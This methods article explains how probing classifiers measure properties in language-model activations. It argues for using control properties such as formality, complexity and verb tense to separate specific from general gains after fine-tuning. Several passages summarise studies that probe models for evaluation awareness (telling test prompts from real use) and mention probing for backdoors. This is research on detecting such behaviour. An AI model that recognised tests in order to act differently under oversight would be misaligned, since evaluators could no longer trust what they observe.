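# Control properties in probing studies: using formality, complexity and verb tense to test whether fine-tuning improved one thing or everything

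## What a probe measures and how its score can mislead

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to predict some property of the text, such as its topic, its verb tense or whether it is true. If the probe does well on new texts, that activity carries information about the property in a form that a simple classifier can detect. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to studies of word vectors from 2015. Researchers have since probed for properties ranging from parts of speech to hidden backdoors.

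Researchers also use probes to compare a model before and after extra training. A higher score for some property may not mean that the training improved the model's handling of that property, because the training may have made any property easier to read from the model's internal activity. Researchers can check for this by probing for properties that the training had no reason to affect. Formality, complexity and verb tense are sensible choices, though there is no standard list.

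### Activations, layers and pooling

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Activations typically contain several thousand numbers (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*), and models range from 30 layers or fewer to 80 or more.

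Each layer adds its own output to the activation it receives from the layer below. Information can therefore persist from one layer to the next, but how easily a probe can read it varies with depth. *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn* (2022) gives an example from a 12-layer model, in which a probe for one grammatical property scored 75.1% at layer 1, rose to 87.4% at layer 10 and fell back to 82.3% at layer 12. A fair comparison of two models therefore has to use probe scores from the same layer.

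A text of 50 tokens produces 50 activations per layer, and pooling reduces them to the single vector that most probes need. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's activation. In most current language models, a token's activation can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text. Mean pooling averages over all tokens, which dilutes a signal that appears in just a few of them. Max pooling keeps the largest value across tokens for each position in the vector, which preserves rare signals but also outliers. The choice can affect accuracy. When Hazenoot and colleagues probed one model for whether sentences from company reports and news concerned social issues, accuracy was 90.3% with last-token pooling, 91.1% with mean pooling and 92.2% with max pooling.

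Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers might train it to imitate example dialogues, or to prefer the better of two answers. The model before this extra training is called the base model. The base and fine-tuned models normally have the same layers and activations of the same size, so researchers can probe both at the same place. They keep the model frozen during probing and train only the probe's weights.

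### The probe and its score

The most common probe is a logistic regression. Write h for the pooled activation of a text at one layer. The probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The function σ squeezes the weighted sum into a value between 0 and 1, which serves as the estimated probability that the text has the property. Training chooses w and b to minimise

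−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²,

where the sum runs over the training texts and y is 1 for texts with the property and 0 for the others. The last term penalises large weights. For a property on a numerical scale, such as a complexity rating, a linear regression can take the place of the logistic one.

Some researchers use a simpler probe, skipping the optimisation and setting w to the difference between the average activations of the two classes. Others use small neural networks, which tend to score higher but are harder to interpret. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a complex probe may itself compute the property from whatever information is in the activations.

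Even a linear probe can fit its training data too well. If each activation has 2,048 numbers and there are only 200 training texts, some choice of weights will almost always reproduce the labels perfectly, even if the labels make no sense. Only the score on held-out texts, which played no part in training, is therefore informative. Researchers often use five-fold cross-validation, in which they split the texts into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth and rotate until every part has served as the test. Any step that prepares the data must also be fitted on the training folds alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), for example, does this when it rescales the activations and compresses them from 2,048 numbers to 16. Closely related texts also belong in the same fold, because otherwise the probe can score well by recognising a topic from the training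 texts.

Accuracy is the share of held-out texts that the probe labels correctly. It is easy to understand, but it depends on the cut-off between "yes" and "no" and on how common the property is. One of the simple baselines in Hazenoot and colleagues, a classifier based on a list of governance-related terms, reached 74% accuracy mostly by answering "no", and it found only about 7% of the sentences that concerned governance.

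AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (often called AUC), does not depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen text with the property a higher score than a randomly chosen text without it. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1.0 is a perfect ordering, and values well below 0.5 mean the probe ranks the texts the wrong way round.

### Four other explanations for a higher score

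Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on conversations about which user requests are harmful. Harmfulness is the target property, the one that fine-tuning should have made easier to read. Researchers then run 1,000 new requests, half of them harmful, through both models and train one probe per model on the last-token activations of the same layer. The AUROC is 0.78 for the base model and 0.86 for the fine-tuned model (both figures are invented). The difference, 0.08, is the gain.

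*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used probes on two sizes of the open Olmo 3 model to detect whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use. The probes' AUROC was above chance at some layers of the base models, rose markedly after fine-tuning on example dialogues, and levelled off through the later training stages.

The two numbers in the invented case could mean that fine-tuning specifically improved the model's representation of harmfulness, as hoped, but at least four other explanations would also fit them.

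First, fine-tuning may have made all properties easier to read. A fine-tuned model has been trained to produce an answer right after the user's text, and it may gather more information of every kind about that text at the last token. Probes for harmfulness and verb tense would then both improve. Heidari and colleagues compared their probe with a random one and concluded that the separation between test prompts and ordinary prompts is specific to evaluation awareness. The comparison supports that conclusion for the level of the score but not for its rise after fine-tuning, since a random direction could stay useless in both models while trained probes for every other property improved. To check for a general gain, one can probe both models for unrelated control properties and subtract the average gain on those from the gain on the target. The difference is the excess gain.

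Second, the probe may have memorised its training data. Testing on held-out data can reveal that a probe has memorised individual texts, but it can miss memorised words, because the same words recur in new texts. If "explosives" appears in harmful requests in both the training and held-out data, a probe that has in effect stored a label for that word will do well on both. It will do better still if fine-tuning made individual words easier to recognise in the activations. According to Belinkov, work by Hewitt and Liang in 2019 showed that much of a probe's high accuracy can come from memorisation, and that linear probes are less prone to this than non-linear ones. A random-label control task checks for this by giving each word type one fixed random label. The probe's score on that task shows how well it can do by memorising alone.

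Third, the probe may have used surface cues, meaning features of wording or format that predict the label without the property itself. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user prompts of matched length. When a language model had rewritten the ordinary prompts in a benchmark layout, such as multiple choice, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as evaluations. Rewriting them in an academic tone without the layout had almost no effect, so the cue was the layout, not the tone. With training data in which format no longer predicted the label, the error fell to 7.2%. Format could also affect the Olmo result. Heidari and colleagues derived their probe from 16 pairs of short prompts that announce either a real user or an evaluator, but they tested it on real conversations against benchmark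 items, which also differ in format.

The check for surface cues is a text-only baseline, a classifier trained on the words without the model's activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a typical version, which uses the same kind of logistic regression as the probe but takes weighted word counts as input. Such baselines can be hard to beat. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, probed six base models and their post-trained versions for whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Converted to AUROC, the probes reached a median of about 0.83 on short chat messages, and a word-frequency classifier reached about 0.89. Layout alone can be nearly enough to detect machine-written text. In three collections of scientific text studied in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026), the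 rates of line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotes and em-dashes gave an AUROC between 0.943 and 0.997.

But word-based classifiers do not always beat probes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-statistics classifier did significantly worse than the activation probe. Which method scores higher can also depend on the language. For sorting questions by type, *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) reports 97.4% accuracy for the best word-based classifier in Arabic and 85.7% for the best probe, while in English the probe scored higher, at 97.3% compared with 83.6%.

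In a before-and-after comparison, a text-only baseline cannot explain a gain by itself, because the texts, and therefore the baseline score, are the same for both models. If that score is high, however, the gain may only mean that the fine-tuned activations carry the cue in the text more clearly.

Finally, the gain may be noise. Test sets are often small. For one probe that Hazenoot and colleagues tested on 500 sentences, the AUROC was 0.914, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.885 to 0.941. A gain of 0.02 between two such scores could easily be luck. Reporting only the best layer also inflates the result, since the highest of 30 noisy scores is partly high by chance. Laubrock avoided this by comparing models at a fixed depth, two thirds of the way up. Researchers can check for noise by repeating the comparison with different random seeds and data splits, and by resampling the same texts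 for both models to estimate the uncertainty of the gain itself. They can also randomly reassign the labels among the examples and run the whole procedure again. This shuffled-label baseline shows what scores arise when there is nothing to find.

### Two meanings of "control"

The word "control" has two easily confused meanings in this field. A control property is a real property of the text that is unrelated to the target. When the target is harmfulness, verb tense is a control property as long as harmful and harmless requests use the tenses equally often. A control task, in Hewitt and Liang's sense, is an artificial task with random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) calls the best possible solver of such a task "a pure memorizer".

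Researchers do not use the terms consistently. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as random labels for inputs, without requiring each word type to keep the same label. Laubrock uses "control task" for a real judgement, whether statements of diverse facts are true, because the base and fine-tuned models already handled it alike. The same study also uses both kinds of control in a training experiment, which trains one group of models on authorship questions with random labels and another on the unrelated question of whether a text was about politics, business or society. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), "control datasets" are training sets for the language model itself in which, for example, every main verb is in the past tense, so tense doesn't help with the task.

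Control properties show whether fine-tuning helped with everything, while random labels show how much a probe can score when there is no real property to find. The random-label test is usually summarized as selectivity, which is the score on the real task minus the score on the random one. Selectivity can mislead anyone who treats it as a test of the fine-tuning. If fine-tuning made every real property easier to read and left the random-label score unchanged, selectivity would rise for both harmfulness and verb tense.

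## Comparing the gain on the target with the gain on unrelated properties

For any property P, let S_base(P) be the probe's held-out score on the base model and S_fine(P) its score on the fine-tuned model. The gain is

G(P) = S_fine(P) − S_base(P).

With a target property T and k control properties C₁ to C_k, the excess gain is

E = G(T) − [G(C₁) + … + G(C_k)] / k.

In the invented harmfulness example, G(T) is 0.08. Suppose that probes for formality, complexity and verb tense gained 0.05, 0.07 and 0.06 on the same texts. The mean control gain is then 0.06 and E is 0.02, so most of the apparent progress on harmfulness was a general improvement that also appeared in the controls. If the controls had gained only 0.01, 0.00 and 0.02, E would be 0.07.

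E is a difference between two differences. Subtracting the base model's score removes whatever makes harmfulness easier or harder to detect than verb tense in both models. Subtracting the controls' gain removes what fine-tuning did to every property. Suppose that a general improvement adds g_T to the target's score and g_C, on average, to the controls' scores, and that fine-tuning adds a further amount s to the target alone. Then

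G(T) = s + g_T and E = s + (g_T − g_C).

Researchers want to know how much of the gain on the target is specific to the target. Subtracting the average gain on the control properties from the gain on the target gives this amount only if the general improvement helps the target exactly as much as it helps the average control.

### Negative controls in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they study a treatment without a randomised trial, because patients who receive it may differ from other patients in many ways. One way to check for the resulting bias is to use a negative-control outcome. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) defines this as an outcome that the treatment does not cause but that is open to the same biases as the outcome of interest. If the treatment still seems to affect it, the study is probably biased. Lipsitch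 and colleagues popularised the term in epidemiology in 2010, taking the idea from laboratory scientists who repeat an experiment without its key ingredient. In a probing study, fine-tuning corresponds to the treatment and a control property to the negative-control outcome.

The closest match to the excess gain comes from research on cystic fibrosis. The drug ivacaftor became available in the United Kingdom in 2012 for the roughly 5% of patients with a particular type of mutation. Almost all of them now take it, so there is no comparable untreated group. Comparing the same patients before and after 2012 is risky because the health of people with cystic fibrosis was improving anyway. Newsome, Daniel and colleagues (2021) therefore also measured the change among patients whose mutations made them ineligible for the drug, and subtracted it from the change among eligible patients (*Using Negative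 Control Outcomes and Difference-in-Differences Analysis to Estimate Treatment Effects*). They estimated that the drug raised lung function by about 6.5 percentage points in the first year, on a scale where 100% is the value predicted for a healthy person.

The eligible patients correspond to the target property, the ineligible patients to a control property, and the two periods to the base and fine-tuned models. The method also has the same weakness, because Newsome and colleagues had to assume that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the drug, which is the condition g_T = g_C. Statisticians call a version of this assumption "additive equi-confounding" (*Experiment-selector cross-validated targeted maximum likelihood estimator for hybrid RCT-external data studies*, 2022).

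Researchers who evaluate public programmes use a related design with "non-equivalent dependent variables". In the *Sustainment, Sustainability, and Spread Study (SSaSSy)*, each quality-improvement team works on one of three problems in residential care: mobility, pain or difficult behaviour. For a team that works on mobility, the pain and behaviour records serve as controls. In probing, too, the choice of controls depends on the intervention. Formality is a control when developers train a model on harmful requests, but it would be the target if they trained the model to write business letters.

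Bots and colleagues distinguish between using negative controls to detect a bias and using them to correct for it. If scores on the controls rise after fine-tuning, fine-tuning probably had some general effect, even if nobody knows how much that effect helped the target. Subtracting the controls' gain from the target's gain is a correction, and it requires the stronger assumption that the general effect was equally large for both. Epidemiologists often don't defend such assumptions. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 studies with negative controls, of which only 4.3% explained why the control should share the biases of the variable of interest.

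### How fine-tuning could make everything easier to read

One possible cause is that fine-tuning moves information to the positions right after the user's text. Laubrock found part of the effect of training there, using two models with public checkpoints from successive training stages. Training had changed the models' answers about who had written a text. When Laubrock copied internal states from one checkpoint into another, the states at positions after the text carried over this change from the middle layers upwards, but those of the text itself did not. The experiment tested only one judgement, through the model's answers, so it does not establish that information about tense or formality moves in the same way. If it does, last-token probes could improve without the model holding more information overall. Repeating the comparison with mean pooling over the text's own tokens would help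 to check this, because a gain that is large at the last token but absent under mean pooling suggests that information has moved.

The scale of the activations matters because most probes are trained with a penalty on large weights. Suppose fine-tuning multiplied every activation by c and changed nothing else. A probe could then make the same predictions with weights divided by c, and its penalty would fall from λ‖w‖² to λ‖w‖²/c². Doubling the activations therefore has the same effect as dividing λ by four. If the penalty was too strong for the base model, this change in scale would improve the probes for all properties. Researchers can prevent this by rescaling each dimension of the activations to the same mean and variance, separately for each model.

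Changes in geometry are harder to undo. A few directions with large but irrelevant variation may dominate the base model's activations, and if fine-tuning shrinks them, a penalised probe will find the useful directions more easily, even if the activations contain no new information. If an invertible linear map turns the old activations into the new ones, a linear probe can in principle separate the same classes in both models, but it may need less data or smaller weights in one of them.

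*Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) shows how strongly such a change can affect scores, although it used sentence-similarity benchmarks rather than probes. The study compared five versions of each model, each with different earlier training, before and after the same contrastive fine-tuning (training that pulls the representations of matching texts together and pushes others apart). Before fine-tuning, versions of the same model differed by as much as 30.0 points out of 100. Afterwards they differed by at most 0.86 points, even though some had learned from deliberately corrupted synonyms. The final score therefore depended almost entirely on the contrastive step and was little use for judging the earlier training.

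Training on chat requests could also improve how a model processes chat requests in general, including their tense and tone. Control properties can reveal this only if researchers measure them on chat requests too. If the harmfulness probe used chat requests and the formality probe used newspaper articles, the formality score might stay the same even though the model had improved on chat requests overall. That improvement would then appear in E as a gain specific to harmfulness.

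### What the subtraction assumes

The controls must be unrelated to the target, meaning that the data which improves the target should not specifically teach the model the controls as well. If harmful requests in the training data were mostly informal, the model might learn formality along with harmfulness. The formality probe's score would then rise, and E would be too small.

If fine-tuning improves a model on two closely related properties, it can be unclear whether the gain is specific to them or general. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. The study fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of how strongly words evoke experiences such as seeing, hearing or moving a hand. One version, trained only on Dutch ratings of the senses, also improved on bodily movement, where the similarity between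 its ratings and human ratings rose from 0.105 to 0.345. Wu and colleagues attribute this to links between sensory and motor representations, but the model may also have become better at giving ratings of any kind. A version trained on sensory data in a question-and-answer format reached only 0.140, so the rating format is a plausible part of the explanation. Testing the models on an unrelated quality, such as how formal a word is, could have distinguished between the two explanations.

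Wu and colleagues offer another argument against what they call a "global boost". They ranked words by how closely the model's ratings matched human ones and found almost no correlation between the rankings before and after fine-tuning (−0.047 for the version trained on English ratings). They conclude that training corrected specific errors. But the rankings cover only the trained task, and training that improved every property could also change which words the model rates most accurately. The result therefore cannot replace a comparison with unrelated properties.

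The comparison assumes that a general improvement would raise scores on the unrelated controls as much as on the target, which is the hardest assumption to defend. Verb tense is often visible at a single verb, while formality may depend on word choices across the whole text. If fine-tuning makes the model carry more information from earlier tokens to the last one, scores on the two properties could rise by very different amounts. Researchers can make equal gains more likely by choosing controls that are about as difficult and as common as the target and depend on a similar amount of the text.

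A control that is too distant from the target usually makes the target look more specific than it is. *Perturbation* (2026) studies how language models represent certain grammatical constructions by disturbing a model with one construction and measuring how far the effect transfers to others. It describes one possible control as "anticonservative", meaning that it would exaggerate the result, because it had so little in common with these constructions. The study instead subtracts the transfer to a minimally different sentence, which has nearly the same context but lacks the construction. Controls also need to be unrelated to the target, so a good one shares the target's texts, format and difficulty but differs in what the probe has to detect.

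The base model's scores on the control properties must also be low enough to rise. If its probe for verb tense already scores 0.99, a general improvement can hardly raise that score, so a flat score is little evidence that fine-tuning improved only the target.

Both models should receive the same tokens, including any markers of the user's and assistant's turns, and every property should use the same kind of probe, layer, pooling and number of training texts. If fine-tuning makes properties easier to read from the activations, a probe trained on 200 texts has more to gain than one trained on 5,000, which may already be close to the best score the activations allow. The layer matters because fine-tuning does not affect all layers equally. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) cites several studies of early language models in which higher layers changed more than lower ones.

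*On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020) found that averaging over tokens gave higher accuracy than reading a single summary token in all the models tested, and reported the change after fine-tuning separately for each pooling method. A probe trained with one pooling method can also perform worse when used with another. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), directions fitted at the last token always did worse when applied to every token with max pooling. Each pooling method therefore needs its own trained probes and its own value of E.

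### Almost every attention head looked moral

A study of moral judgement shows how far a raw difference can mislead. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked for attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier tokens) that influence a model's moral verdicts. They used pairs of phrases such as comforting and mocking a crying child, each followed by "is morally". They ran the model on the worse phrase, replaced one head's output with its output from the run on the better phrase, and recorded how far the answer moved. As controls, they used pairs about neutral matters, such as the weather in Paris in summer and in winter.

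In the base models, between 47% and 100% of heads had a significantly larger effect on the moral pairs (442 of 512 in Llama-3.2-1B). The average effect across all heads was also larger on moral pairs, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3 in most of the base models. Almost every head shared this difference, which Liga and colleagues call the offset, so the counts alone don't show that most heads specialize in morality.

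In this study, finding that one head has a larger effect on moral prompts than on neutral ones is like finding that a probe for one property scores higher on the fine-tuned model than on the base model. Either result is hard to interpret without the same comparison for the other heads or properties.

Liga and colleagues removed the offset by dividing each head's effect by the total effect of all heads on the same pair. In most models the leading head still stood out, but by less. In the five base models where it still stood out, its average share on moral pairs was 2.4 to 3.8 times its share on neutral pairs, compared with a ratio of at least 4.6 for raw effects. Dividing corrects for an influence that multiplies all effects, while subtracting corrects for one that adds the same amount to each. It is rarely obvious which kind of influence better describes probe scores, so it is worth checking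 whether a conclusion holds under both corrections.

A pilot with Llama-3.2-1B used 81 pairs as better controls. These involved other norms, such as good manners, and also ended in "is morally". The average effect on moral pairs was only 1.03 times that on these controls, compared with 2.25 times that on the original ones. The offset therefore came from the original controls' different wording, different answer words or neutral content, but the pilot did not show which. In the main test, on new pairs, the ten heads that had looked most moral in each model carried the same share of the effect for moral judgements as for judgements by other norms (ratio 1.00 across 14 models, 97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07), so they belonged to a general system for evaluation.

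In another apparent success, Liga and colleagues found 91 features (directions that a separate tool had learned from the activations) that responded to moral prompts in one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, but these features mostly detected the word "morally". Their average activation was 0.150 on moral prompts and 0.001 on neutral ones. Ending the neutral prompts in "morally" raised their average to 0.096, and ending the moral prompts in "typically" lowered theirs to 0.007. A probing study could be misled in the same way if its target and control datasets had different formats.

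Using new pairs in the main test also guarded against selection bias. When researchers pick heads for their large effect on certain pairs, part of that effect is due to chance. Picking the layer with the largest gain for harmfulness biases E upwards in the same way, because chance inflates the target's score at that layer but not the controls' scores. Using separate texts to choose the layer avoids this bias.

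### Reading the pattern of gains

E is easiest to interpret alongside the gains that produced it, because very different patterns can give the same value.

| Pattern | Excess gain | Most direct reading | What else to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target up, controls flat | Close to the target's gain | Fine-tuning made the target easier to read, with no sign of a general gain | The controls may have had no room to rise, or too few texts to show a change |
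| Target and controls up by similar amounts | Near zero | A general gain is enough to explain the target's rise | The controls may be related to the target and have risen with it |
| All up, target by more | Positive, but below the target's gain | Part of the gain is general and part specific | The split depends on the controls responding as strongly as the target |
| Target up, controls down | Above the target's gain | The target improved while other information became harder to read | The target's own gain may be small |
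| Controls up more than the target | Negative | There is no evidence of a specific gain | The target may be near its maximum, or training may have helped a control directly |

When the controls fall, E can overstate the improvement in the target. If harmfulness gains 0.02 and the controls lose 0.06 on average, E is 0.08, the same as if harmfulness had gained 0.08 and the controls had not changed. E would be positive even if harmfulness had not improved at all. Harmfulness might also have fallen if training had not specifically protected it, but that argument again assumes that it would have responded like the controls. A developer who wants a better harmfulness detector will care more about the 0.02 gain than about E.

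A control score that stays flat can also mislead. Bots and colleagues note that a negative control can show no effect because the study has too little data or because two biases cancel out. In probing, fine-tuning might make all information easier to read at the last token while also overwriting some of the model's information about verb tense. The tense score would barely change, and the general gain would go unnoticed. Conversely, Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, point out that a biased control does not necessarily mean that the main comparison is biased. A rise in one control may have a cause that did not affect the target, which is one reason to use several controls.

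Several controls may disagree, however. Gains of 0.06, 0.00 and −0.06 average to zero, although fine-tuning changed two of the three properties. Bots and colleagues warn that pooling such results can hide real bias, and mention that controls could be ranked in advance by how well they meet the assumptions. They also recommend deciding beforehand what counts as no effect. A probing study could, for example, count a control as showing no effect only if the whole confidence interval for its gain lies between −0.02 and 0.02. An interval from −0.05 to 0.07 also includes zero, but it is compatible with a general gain almost as large as the 0.08 gain for harmfulness.

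With many more controls, researchers could use the spread of the gains as well as their mean. Schuemie and colleagues developed such a method for drug studies, using 37 negative controls in one example and 67 in another. They fitted a normal distribution to the apparent effects of treatments that should have had no effect, then judged the effect of interest against it. A probing study with dozens of control properties could check whether the target's gain is unusually large compared with the controls' gains. Formality, complexity and verb tense are too few for that, so a study that uses only these three should report each gain separately next to the mean.

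## Choosing and labelling formality, complexity and verb tense

Because there are only three control properties, a badly chosen or badly labelled one can change the excess gain considerably. Formality is a property of style, complexity mainly of sentence structure, and verb tense of grammar. Researchers have published labelled texts and probing results for all three, but they did not collect the texts to compare a base model with a fine-tuned one, so each dataset needs some adapting.

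### Formality

*Representation of Lexical Stylistic Features in Language Models' Embedding Space* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2023) uses an everyday definition of formal language as "the way one talks to a superior" and casual language as the way one talks to friends. Linguists have not agreed on a technical definition. Some define formality by social distance and shared knowledge, others by the absence of slang and bad grammar. For *An Empirical Analysis of Formality in Online Communication*, Pavlick and Tetreault (2016) therefore gave their annotators only a brief description and told them to follow their instincts. Five people rated each sentence from −3 (very informal) to 3 (very formal), and the mean rating became the label.

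The resulting collection has 4,977 sentences from the forum Yahoo Answers, 1,701 from emails, 2,775 from news sites and 1,821 from blogs. The news and blog sentences come from *SQUINKY! A Corpus of Sentence-level Formality, Informativeness, and Implicature* (Lahiri, 2015), which contains 7,032 rated sentences in all. Raters agreed well on emails and forum posts, with intraclass correlations of 0.83 and 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement), but poorly on news, at 0.39. This is encouraging for studies of chat requests, which probably resemble forum posts more than news.

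A sentence can have a mean formality rating near zero because raters agree that it is neutral or because they disagree about it. All five raters gave "You should try herbal peppermint tea" a score between −1 and 1, while a sentence that mixed formal and informal elements received scores from −3 to 3. Researchers who need a yes-or-no label can drop sentences rated near the middle of the scale, but this makes the probe's task easier and may raise its score towards the maximum.

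A probe trained on the whole collection could predict formality fairly well just by recognising the source, because news sentences averaged 0.7 and forum sentences −0.7. The forum and email sentences in the original files were also tokenized, which typically puts spaces around punctuation. The version described in Hugging Face's *Sentence-level formality annotations for news, blogs, email and QA forums* reverses this. Anyone using the original files should check that spacing does not predict the rating.

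Pairing each informal sentence with a formal rewrite removes most differences in topic. Rao and Tetreault (2018), in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset*, paid crowd workers to rewrite informal forum sentences formally, which produced about 110,000 pairs. One worker turned "Gotta see both sides of the story" into "You have to consider both sides of the story". The two versions have nearly the same average length (11.9 and 12.6 words), so length is a weak cue, but capitals and punctuation are much stronger cues. In a sample of the rewrites, 46% changed the capitalisation and 40% the punctuation, so a probe could score well by detecting a lower-case first letter. Converting both versions to lower case and removing their punctuation eliminates these cues but makes the text slightly unnatural. Both versions of a sentence also belong in the same cross-validation fold.

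Lyu and colleagues measured how well models encode formality without training a classifier. They took seven pairs of phrases with similar meanings, such as "my dad" and "father", and computed

v = (1/7) Σ [h(formal phrase) − h(casual phrase)],

where h is the model's vector for the phrase and the sum runs over the seven pairs. Subtraction largely cancels the shared meaning and leaves the difference in style. To score a new sentence, they took the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction) between v and the vector of each word, and averaged the results.

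The test was to pick the more formal sentence of each pair in Rao and Tetreault's dataset. With vectors from layer 12 of the 24-layer model RoBERTa-large, the method was right 82.4% of the time. GloVe, an older model that gives each word the same vector in every context, reached 82.8%. Much of what distinguishes formal from informal sentences therefore lies in the individual words. Averaging RoBERTa-large's layers up to layer 23 raised the accuracy to 86.7%. These figures do not predict a probe's accuracy, because choosing between two versions of a sentence is easier than judging one sentence alone.

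The earliest layers worked best for measuring formality in single words and phrases, but the best layer for sentences varied by model. All the models date from the era of BERT, an early language model released in 2018, so researchers using current chat models should measure formality at every layer of their own base model.

Formality is easy to confuse with length and reading difficulty. Across the four genres, Pavlick and Tetreault found rank correlations of 0.23 to 0.53 between formality and sentence length, and of 0.41 to 0.63 between formality and a standard readability score. But when they used the readability score to pick the more formal of two versions of the same sentence, it was right only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the overlap seems to come from differences in what people write about and how much they write, which is another reason to use paired rewrites.

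Formality is a poor control when the target is politeness, respect or professional tone, because training a model on courteous customer-service dialogues will probably teach it formal wording too. This is a risk even though the measured correlation between formality and politeness is only 0.14 and insults can be formal. Formality is also a doubtful control for a probe that detects abuse, since sarcastic and insulting posts tend to be less formal (correlations of −0.25 and −0.22).

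### Complexity

Complexity has several definitions that don't always agree. Lyu and colleagues define it by audience: simple language suits children or non-native speakers, and complex language suits academics or experts. Other researchers calculate it from the sentence. Four common measures are:

- **Flesch-Kincaid grade level**, a readability formula: 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59. Higher values mean harder text.
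- **Lexical density**, the share of words that are nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs.
- **Tree depth**, the number of links from the top of the sentence's grammatical tree down to its deepest word.
- **Average dependency length**, the mean distance between each word and the word it depends on grammatically (its head). For N words, this is Σ |position of word − position of head| / (N − 1), leaving out the main word of the sentence, which has no head.

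Two invented eight-word sentences show how much the measures can differ. The tree measures follow Universal Dependencies, a widely used scheme for grammatical annotation.

| Measure | "Some local politicians publicly criticised the new regulations." | "The cat that the dog chased ran away." |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid grade level | 15.6 | 0.8 |
| Lexical density | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Tree depth | 2 | 4 |
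| Average dependency length | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The sentence about politicians is more complex by the first two measures, because its words are long and carry more content. But the sentence about the cat is more complex by the other two, because one clause sits inside another and separates "cat" from "ran". Researchers should therefore choose a measure of complexity before they see any results, and name it when they report a gain.

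A large dataset already exists for tree depth. *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced ten probing tasks built from sentences in novels, now part of the SentEval toolkit. Each task has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences. In the TreeDepth task, the probe sorts sentences into eight classes, one for each depth from 5 to 12. These depths are not comparable with those in the table above, because TreeDepth uses trees of nested phrases and the table uses links between words.

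Longer sentences normally have deeper syntax trees. Conneau and colleagues chose sentences so that length and tree depth were uncorrelated, and a classifier given only the length then scored 18.1%, against 17.9% for always guessing the most common class. The same precaution is worthwhile with any complexity measure, because otherwise the probe may just detect length.

Tree depth is hard to read from activations. *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn* (Alajrami and Aletras, 2022) quotes an earlier result of 41.3% for BERT on this task and 29.8% for an untrained copy with random weights. The labels are also imperfect because they come from an automatic parser. One of Conneau's colleagues checked 200 test sentences by hand and found that the parser's label was right for 84% of them.

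More recently, *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* calculated six measures for about 8,600 questions in seven languages and probed the 12 layers of the multilingual model Glot500-m. Probes predicted tree depth best from layer 2, lexical density from layer 3 and average dependency length from layer 4. For tree depth, the probe's mean squared error was 0.002, compared with 0.013 for the best classifier based on word counts. Word counts did better on the other two measures, with errors of 0.007 against the probe's 0.013 for dependency length and 0.033 against 0.036 for lexical density. The comparison is loose because each figure comes from the language where that method did best. It still favours tree depth as a control, because word counts predict it much less accurately than the activations do.

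The audience-based definition has a similar weakness for short texts. When Lyu and colleagues compared pairs of words or phrases, treating the rarer wording as more complex was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the best single layer of any model. On pairs of sentences from ordinary and simplified Wikipedia articles, accuracy was 51.0% for word frequency, 60.0% for GloVe and 76.5% for the best layer. Sentence complexity therefore depends on context far more than formality does.

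Complexity should not serve as a control if fine-tuning targets text simplification, reading level or expertise. It also should not if the target depends on length, such as whether an answer is too wordy, unless the complexity labels are independent of length. Question difficulty is a less obvious problem, because hard questions may well have more elaborate sentences, so a model that learns to recognise them could also come to represent sentence structure more clearly.

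### Verb tense

Tense places an event in the past, present or future relative to the moment of speaking. It differs from aspect, which describes whether the event is complete, ongoing or repeated. "She drove" and "she was driving" share a tense but differ in aspect.

In SentEval's Tense task, the label is the tense of the verb in the main clause. An automatic tagger marks verb forms, and Conneau and colleagues counted two of its tags as present and one as past. No verb form that determines the label appears in both the training and the test sentences, so a probe can't succeed by memorising that "walked" is past. But it can use the other verbs as cues, because in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence. A classifier based on word frequencies reached 77.7% this way, and averaging fixed word vectors gave 89.1%, close to the 90.0% that Alajrami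 and Aletras quote for BERT.

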